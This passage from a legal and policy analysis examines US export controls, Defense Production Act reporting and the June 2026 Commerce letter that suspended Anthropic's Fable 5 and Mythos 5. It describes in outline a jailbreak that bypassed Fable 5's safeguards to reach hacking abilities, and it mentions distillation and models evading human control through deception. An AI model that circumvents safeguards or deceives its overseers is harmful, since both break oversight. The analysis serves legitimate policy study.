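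Taking comments beforehand might have helped, because BIS was changing a position that companies had relied on for years. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a 2009 BIS advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the new rule's statements about whether earlier data-centre deals were legal are contestable.

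Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, a deadline that Gayed calculates as 17 February 2027. That leaves BIS 29 days after the comment period ends, and it has no obligation to respond before the deadline. One argument for acting this way is that a long public proposal would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and move work before the restriction began. That argument is much weaker for a rule about how American developers test their models, since a few months' warning would mostly give them time to prepare.

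The November rule also removed the control on model weights, including the provision on weights produced abroad and the definition of model weights in the EAR. This was the first US export control on AI models, and BIS never enforced it. BIS kept a few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. ECRA allowed one administration to create the control and the next to remove it without a public proposal, and a later administration could reinstate it just as quickly.

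### How much of an AI safety rule could be an export rule

BIS could use the H200 rule as a model for attaching safety duties to an export licence. To qualify for case-by-case review under that rule, an exporter must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States and show that the buyer will screen its customers. BIS could similarly refuse to license exports of a frontier model's weights unless the developer had tested the model for its usefulness in making biological weapons. Such a rule would probably count as significant and go to OIRA, but BIS would not have to take comments first. Based on past practice, it might publish little more than an estimate of paperwork hours.

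Export rules have limited reach because a developer can sell access to a model abroad without exporting it. According to Wiley, BIS has long held that no export occurs when foreign customers use software on an American server, so long as they cannot download it and do not receive its code or any controlled technology. Many frontier models reach users this way, with the weights staying on the developer's machines. The November rule narrows BIS's position on computing power from foreign data centres, but it does not turn ordinary use of an American chatbot into an export. A testing condition on weight exports would apply to a company that copies its model to a data centre in Singapore, but not to one that serves the same customers from Virginia. It also would not protect Americans from a dangerous model released only in the United States.

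## How far can the Defense Production Act support reporting by AI developers?

The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from a company about work it does entirely inside the United States, which export controls mostly cannot reach. In September 2024 BIS proposed to use this power to make AI developers report on their largest models every quarter. BIS called the proposal significant under Executive Order 12866 and asked for public comments, even though it was relying on a national-defence statute. The administration changed before BIS issued a final rule.

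Congress passed the act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the act originally had seven main parts, or titles, but in 1953 Congress did not renew the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit. Title I, which is still in force, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work. Title III provides money for expanding production, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power to collect information.

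### The survey power and its procedure

Section 705 of the act lets the president require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, to enforce or administer the act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS carries out most of these studies as mandatory surveys of a particular industry.

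Before the government requests information under section 705, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. A frontier AI developer could easily pay the fine, but the prison term is a serious threat to its executives. If a company requests confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence.

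The act also has its own rulemaking procedure in section 709, codified as *Public participation in rulemaking*. This section exempts regulations under the act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, the part of the APA that contains notice and comment, but imposes many of the same requirements itself. The agency must publish the regulation, give the public at least 30 days to comment, consider every comment and publish written responses with the final version. The 30-day minimum is half the 60 days Executive Order 12866 recommends, but far more than companies get under ECRA. Section 709 does not exempt regulations from the APA's separate chapter on court review, sections 701 to 706.

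Before 1992, the Defense Production Act required an agency issuing a rule only to state that it had consulted industry representatives, and an inaccurate statement did not invalidate the rule. In 1992, Congress replaced this requirement with one for comment from the general public.

The agency can issue a temporary regulation at once if "urgent and compelling circumstances" make prior comment impracticable. It must publish its reasons and take comments for at least 30 days before making the regulation final. The section sets no limit on how long a temporary regulation can last. If a developer discovered that its new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, BIS might use this exception to demand reports from every other developer of similar models within days.

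None of this affects OIRA review.

### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It also told the department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster, meaning a set of connected machines that can train such a model. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly useful model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

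BIS began with a one-off mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing* notes that major developers and computing providers had already answered it when BIS proposed a permanent rule. BIS could therefore collect this kind of information without a new regulation. A regulation would require regular reports and cover companies that BIS had not surveyed.

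The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, with comments due by 11 October, exactly the 30-day minimum. It would have applied to any American company or individual, and anyone located in the United States, who planned within six months to do either of the following:

- train an AI model using more than 10^26 computational operations, such as additions or multiplications; or
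- acquire, build or come to possess a cluster with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

A company whose cluster just meets the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a model that meets the 10^26-operation threshold in about a month. The run would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, at the cluster's theoretical maximum speed, but real training runs use perhaps 40% of that maximum. BIS asked for comments on whether to change these thresholds.

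Each reporting company would have emailed BIS a brief notice every January, April, July and October. A notice sent on 15 April would have listed activities planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped all such activities would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

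The follow-up questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected those activities from attack, who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured the weights. They also had to cover the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and any steps the company had taken in response. BIS named four subjects of particular interest: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A final category covered any other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security.

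BIS planned to send the exact questions privately, and its list of topics was explicitly not exhaustive, so the public could comment on the reporting system but not on most of what BIS would ask. This would have made the system easy to update as models changed, but it would also have let BIS expand the reporting duty without another round of comments.

BIS had to connect the reporting requirement to the national defence. The act defines this as programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain aid to foreign nations, and directly related activities. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether suitable models would be available, reliable and secure. It added that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used AI to develop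 weapons. The red-team results fit this last argument best. But BIS mostly justified a safety rule by the needs of military suppliers, because the act was meant to serve those needs.

### What the reports would have cost

BIS said its proposal was a significant regulatory action under Executive Order 12866. It did not claim the order's military exclusion, even though its entire legal case rested on national defence. If BIS did not think this rule pertained to a military function, an agency would have trouble claiming that a domestic testing rule did. BIS did not say why the proposal was significant, but the most likely reason is that it raised novel legal or policy issues, since its estimated cost was so low.

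The proposal contained no cost-benefit analysis or dollar estimate. BIS estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of small organizations. It planned to collect the answers under a paperwork approval it already held for industry surveys.

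Split among 15 companies, 5,000 hours a year is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarter, which is roughly a sixth of one full-time employee's time. At $200 an hour, an assumed rate for a mix of engineers and lawyers, each company would spend about $67,000 a year and the industry $1 million. The total would have reached the $200 million threshold then in force for a full regulatory impact analysis only if the companies' time cost $40,000 an hour. BIS's figure looks low for a company that must describe its security and summarize tests of several models, but even ten times as much work would take fewer than two full-time employees per company.

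The table compares this with the cost of two stronger duties. The last column shows how much each duty would have to lower the yearly chance of a catastrophe to break even, if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, as in the earlier example. The 5,000 hours comes from BIS, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

| Duty | Assumed cost in a year | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
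| Report on models and clusters | $1 million (5,000 hours at $200) | 1 in 10 million |
| Test every frontier model before release | $200 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Withhold one model for six months | $2 billion (a model that would earn $4 billion a year) | 1 in 5,000 |

The revenue a developer loses by withholding a model overstates the cost to society, since some customers would use an older model or a competitor's. Still, a reporting duty costs so little that analysts could disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred without changing the result of a cost-benefit analysis. This is probably why reporting is a popular first step for governments. The benefits are harder to estimate because a report prevents harm only if someone acts on it. An analysis would have to estimate how often officials would learn something new and have the power to act on it.

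The hours also leave out some of the rule's drawbacks. A government database describing how every leading developer protects its weights would be a valuable target for spies, and BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive when it asked for comments on how to store it. The rule might also have given developers a reason to test less. It covered the results of tests that a company had run but did not require any testing, so a company that never looked for dangerous capabilities would have had no results to report.

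### Objections to the reporting duty

One objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and a small model trained on the right data can be more dangerous in a particular field than a large general one. BIS's own plans reflected this, with a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as computers improve. BIS wrote in 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but that would not stay true for long.

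The usual reply is that a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities until it exists. The threshold also decided only who had to answer questions, so catching a harmless model would waste a few hundred hours of its developer's time, which is tolerable. The objection is stronger when the threshold misses a dangerous model, which is a worse mistake. Commerce could have lowered the threshold, but it would first have needed to learn about small dangerous models from another source.

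Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, object that questions about who possesses the weights and how the company protects them make little sense once the company has published them. They might also worry that their answers would be used to argue for restricting publication, though the rule itself would not have stopped anyone from publishing a model. BIS's definition of a company also included universities and research centres, but few of them could afford a run of 10^26 operations. Someone who adapted a published model would not have had to report unless the adaptation itself used that much computing power.

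This reply is much weaker at the threshold for biological models. A training run at that threshold, 10^23 operations, takes about 70,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that costs around $200,000, which a university laboratory can afford. A reporting duty at this level would therefore cover more researchers who have little legal support, but also work closer to the danger that most worries the government.

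The legal objection is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was turning a power Congress created for studying industry into permanent safety supervision. An industry study normally has an end, and the requirement to define its scope and purpose suggests a limited inquiry. The information also has to help administer the act, which is mainly about supplying the military and other defence programmes. The dangers of a chatbot sold to the public are only indirectly connected to that purpose. BIS made this objection easier to argue when its announcement described the reports as vital for "ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the proposal contained no such standards.

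The text of section 705, however, is broad. It lets the president require reports "by regulation", which suits a continuing duty better than a single survey, and it says that the authority "includes" industry studies, without limiting it to them. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, so information about biological weapons has a fairly direct connection to national defence. It is also hard to argue that the rule, at a cost of about $1 million a year, settled a matter of vast economic importance.

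BIS would probably have had a sound legal basis for asking about planned training runs, computing clusters and the security of model weights, which all concern the capacity of an important industry. Asking for the results of red-team tests related to weapons seems defensible too. The open-ended request for other information on safety and reliability would have been hardest to justify, especially if BIS had used it to ask about harms unrelated to defence, such as bad medical advice.

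### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. An online index of federal rules lists no final version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In 2026 the government turned to a voluntary framework instead.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to do so. That power comes from the act itself, and Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates it to the Commerce Department. BIS still uses it. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, Newsroom America reported. A future administration could quickly send AI developers another survey, or propose the quarterly rule again with a new 30-day comment period and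 another OIRA review.

The government could also use section 705 for part of the hypothetical incident rule. A duty to report stolen weights within three days fits the power to "require such reports", and such thefts are more closely linked to national defence than routine safety information is. The testing rule fits much less well, because the power to demand test results doesn't include the power to make a developer run tests. The government might try to run its own tests by treating a model as property it can inspect, but this would stretch a provision written for factories and account books. Whatever the tests found, section 705 would not let officials order the developer to fix the model or delay its release.

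### Can priority orders change what a developer does?

Title I of the act lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fulfil it before other work when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also covers allocation, which means directing how companies use materials, services and facilities.

The government could use a priority order to buy safety tests from a laboratory, or a more secure version of a model for its own use. The order would cover only what the company supplies to the government, not its sales to others. Allocation might go further. For example, reserving scarce AI chips for defence work could delay a commercial training run. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the finding the president must make, that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence,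 and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The statute attaches this finding to controls on the general distribution of a material, so a single priority order may not need it. The finding concerns shortages and does not address whether a model is too dangerous to release.

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against an AI developer for nearly the opposite purpose. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to provide unrestricted access. He said the Pentagon would otherwise either cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the act to make it tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to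 back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that to the company's knowledge its two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models, DW reported.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the act's ambiguities help both sides, and that whether it allows this depends on exactly what the government demands. If the Pentagon ordered the Claude it already used, but without the contract terms forbidding those two uses, it could say that it was only buying an existing product. Anthropic could answer that Commerce's regulations on priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. If the Pentagon instead ordered a version retrained to drop its safeguards, Anthropic could say that it did not supply such a product, which is another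 ground for refusal under the same regulations.

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that Congress had not passed the act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). They warned that using it this way would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on. The Congressional Research Service's August account of recent uses of the act described minerals and energy projects but no order to an AI developer.

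If courts read Title I broadly enough for one administration to use priority orders to make a developer add safeguards, the next could rely on the same reading to order their removal, which is what the Pentagon wanted. The survey power carries less of this risk because, at worst, an administration could ask for too much information or fail to keep the answers secret.

### A law that keeps expiring

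Most of the act is temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress let the act lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that Congress then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. The Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, a stopgap spending law signed in early September, extended it to 11 December 2026.

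During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already have a rating (*Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). The survey power should last longer, because section 705 gives it to the president while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But the U.S. Code also lists section 705 among the provisions that expire with the act, so a developer that did not want to answer could argue that the survey power had expired too. Short extensions of the act are a poor foundation for a reporting system whose value comes from comparing quarters over several years.

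A House committee approved the DPA Modernization Act 41–0 in April 2026. The bill would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out unless the president first declared an emergency. The bill would also put more emphasis on public health events in the definition of national defence, which would strengthen the case for asking developers whether their models could help someone start a pandemic. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

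## What happens when the government acts by letter or agreement instead of by rule?

In June 2026 the secretary of commerce caused two of the most capable AI models in the world to go offline for more than two weeks by sending a letter to one company rather than issuing a rule. Executive Order 12866 did not require OIRA to review the letter, because the order covers only agency statements of general applicability that the agency intends to have the force of law.

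A letter to one company can have the force of law, since ignoring it may be a crime, but it does not apply generally. A voluntary framework may be open to every developer but lacks the force of law because nobody has to follow it. An agency that acts in either way does not need the order's military and foreign-affairs exclusion or a waiver from OIRA.

Most of the other requirements on rules don't apply either. The ten-for-one order counts only actions that are significant under Executive Order 12866. The Congressional Review Act excludes rules of particular applicability, so the agency need not submit such a letter to Congress before it takes effect. A demand for information from a single company falls below the Paperwork Reduction Act's minimum of ten respondents. The APA defines a rule more broadly, to include statements of particular applicability, but ECRA exempts export controls from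 the APA's rulemaking requirements.

Letters and agreements may not always avoid OIRA review. If BIS sent the same letter to every frontier developer, OIRA could reasonably treat the letters as a single rule. Clark's 2025 guidance also brings many guidance documents under review, so even a voluntary framework might have to go to OIRA if an agency writes it for a whole industry. But OIRA is part of the White House, and it is unlikely to insist on reviewing something that other White House officials arranged.

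### Is-informed letters

BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for an export that the EAR would otherwise allow. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not publish the letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), BIS has regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, naming Chinese buyers that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. A public restriction often follows. For example, Nvidia received a letter about its AI chips in August 2022, about six weeks before BIS issued its first major chip controls on China.

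Secrecy and speed are easy to defend in such cases because the government may know things about a buyer that the seller does not, a public proposal would give the buyer time to stock up, and the letter affects only a small part of the seller's business. None of these reasons applied to the letter that Commerce sent in June 2026.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company, who said that the government had tested Fable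 5 before its release and approved it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. The government learned of the researchers' report, and officials called Anthropic on 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce.

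Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's requirement that Anthropic apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

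Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily after that. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 companies, government agencies and other institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

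On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay written while the controls were in force, described the first letter as secret and issued without warning.

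Anthropic made several commitments in return. 9to5Mac reported that Lutnick's letter listed three: looking for and addressing security risks in the models, helping officials draw up protocols for later releases, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic itself announced that it would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also assign technical staff to help government evaluators and set aside computing power for government research. Commerce obtained these promises in eighteen days, and they overlap with the imagined testing and incident rules. But they do not bind Anthropic's competitors, and a later administration may find it hard to hold Anthropic to them.

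### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In his account, a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails that kept ordinary Fable 5 users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a bypass that let people use those abilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after begging Anthropic for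 hours to cooperate.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the refusal. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. On the refusal, a source close to the company told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes.

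The main factual question is whether the jailbreak gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had left out. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is fairly strong evidence that this jailbreak was minor, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. It does not show that a worse jailbreak was unlikely.

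The government's evidence is much harder to assess, because it reached the public mostly through Sacks and unnamed officials. Officials may have had another reason to act. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which might let the group copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. If that was the real concern, Anthropic would have been negotiating over the wrong problem, and fixing the jailbreak would not have addressed it.

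In the end Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

### The legal basis

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, a part of ECRA on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers exports that might help foreign military intelligence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power.

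Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out two steps. Under subsection (a), the president runs a continuing process in which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, among others, identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must "include a notice and comment period". Under subsection (b), the secretary of commerce then controls exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". These may be interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence.

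Congress therefore allowed Commerce to use letters, but only for technology that the interagency process had identified. Anthropic had released the two models only three days before the letter, so there cannot have been a comment period on those specific models. Commerce could argue that the word "interim" lets it act before the process is complete. That reading would make sense in an emergency, but it does not match the statute's wording. Commerce could also point to 2018, when BIS took comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence, but that is weak support for controlling two specific products eight years later. ECRA's exemption from the APA does not remove the comment requirement, because that requirement comes from ECRA itself.

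Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about this on 18 June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They cited the wrong paragraph, section 4817(b)(2)(B), for the comment requirement. That paragraph requires the secretary, when choosing how strict a control should be, to consider which countries already face restrictions and the technology's likely users and uses. This raises a separate difficulty, because Lutnick's requirement applied equally to a bank in Toronto and an army laboratory in Beijing.

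The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency but protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. That protection also limits one of the two powers that Lutnick used, because section 4817(b)(4) forbids the secretary to control technology described in the same part of IEEPA. The Harvard Law Review essay, however, describes the protection as a limit that the EAR lack. It is unclear whether a model or its answers would count as informational materials.

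The military-intelligence provision does not depend on the interagency process. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Commerce might reply that anyone in a friendly country could pass the model's answers to an unfriendly one. That argument has some merit, but it would also justify a worldwide ban on almost anything useful to a spy.

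### Is using a model remotely an export?

Both provisions cover only exports, re-exports and transfers, but Anthropic's customers use the models on a server and never receive the weights.

For users inside the United States, Commerce relied on the deemed export rule. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's country. If a company in California shows a controlled chip design to an engineer from India, it has legally exported the design to India. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

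How well this idea fits depends on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the weights the easiest case because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would affect foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary users. It might even have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. In June the EAR still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on certain model weights, and enforcing it would have had the same limitation.

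Commerce could instead treat dangerous answers as the export. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a controlled cyberattack tool might qualify. Commerce would then have had to identify the controlled items that the answers could help someone build or use, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not do so in his letter. Most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with such items. A ban on all foreign use would therefore make sense only as a precaution, based on the view that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

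Under the broadest theory, access to the running model is itself an export. This conflicts with BIS's long-standing position on cloud software, set out in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that were still on its website in June. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

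The government's best argument is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of the model, selling access resembles a slow transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Under the EAR, giving a foreign person in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good but imperfect, because distillation at scale may recover more of a model's value with less work. Even so, the distillation argument would not support cutting off a user who asks ten questions a day.

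No court settled the matter while the controls were in force, though one customer sued on 23 June. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS explicit power over remote access. BIS did not adopt the broad theory in its November 2026 rule on data centres.

### No interagency review

At a House budget hearing on 14 July, BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said that the letter's controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). When a company applies for an export licence, officials from State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler said that BIS does not "necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for an is-informed letter. As a result, a licence to let one foreign customer use Fable 5 would have received a wider formal review than the decision to require licences for all foreign customers.

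He did not mean that Commerce acted alone. The national cyber director and the treasury secretary joined the calls with Anthropic, according to Politico. But the departments of State, Defense and Energy had no formal opportunity to object. Kessler may be right about BIS's usual letters, which rest on the EAR. His view is harder to support for section 4817, which requires an interagency process to identify the technology first.

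Kessler also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said it was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests AI models. Anthropic, however, reported that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is compatible with Kessler's account, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw. A published evaluation would have shown how serious CAISI thought the flaw was.

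### What a rulemaking would have made public

BIS publishes little even when it issues a rule, so the table compares the June letter with both a typical BIS interim final rule and an ordinary rule under the APA.

| | June letter | BIS interim final rule | Ordinary APA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Every company with a covered model | Every company with a covered model |
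| Official text | Private, though reporters obtained copies | In the Federal Register | In the Federal Register, first as a proposal |
| OIRA review | None required | If significant | If significant |
| Evidence | A stated risk of diversion, without details | A summary of the reasons | Reasons and the main data behind them |
| Costs | No estimate | Often only paperwork hours | Full analysis if the economic effect is large enough |
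| Outside views | Private talks with the company | Comments after the rule takes effect | Comments first, with answers to the significant ones |

Even a minimal BIS rule would have forced Commerce to define the models it was worried about with a technical test, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. Any other model that met the test would have come under the same control. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 and several others could do what Fable 5 did, officials would have seen this while drafting the rule. Commerce would then have had to restrict those models too, find a better test, or drop the idea. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the models fairly quickly by publishing the technical features that concern it under 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list.

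An ordinary rulemaking would also have revealed the costs. A model that earns about $2 billion a year would lose $100 million in revenue over eighteen days, enough to reach the economic threshold in Executive Order 12866. Some of that lost revenue would not be a loss to society, because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. Other costs might be larger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and defenders had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in a letter of 3 August that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension.

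An agency would also have had to compare alternatives. Commerce could have restricted access only from China and Russia, exempted Anthropic's staff from the start, or set a deadline for a better classifier. The second letter and the final settlement adopted versions of the staff exemption and the classifier deadline, which suggests that a few days of structured comment might have produced a narrower control at the outset.

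OIRA review would also have made the role of outsiders clearer, because OIRA keeps a public log of meetings. Reporters had to piece together Amazon's part in the June decision from unnamed sources, and at the hearing Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon may have acted out of ordinary caution, but it sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's, and the public has an interest in knowing when one company's warning leads the government to shut down another's product.

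Some of the most important evidence would have stayed secret under any procedure. Attackers could have learned the jailbreak from a detailed notice, and intelligence about Chinese access would be classified. Commerce also could not have waited 60 days for comments if it believed that the public had access to a cyberweapon. It could have sent the letter as a stopgap and published a general rule soon afterwards, as BIS has often done with chips, but no such rule followed.

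### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to deal with dangerous models by agreement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to create two things, the first being classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects government systems, uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

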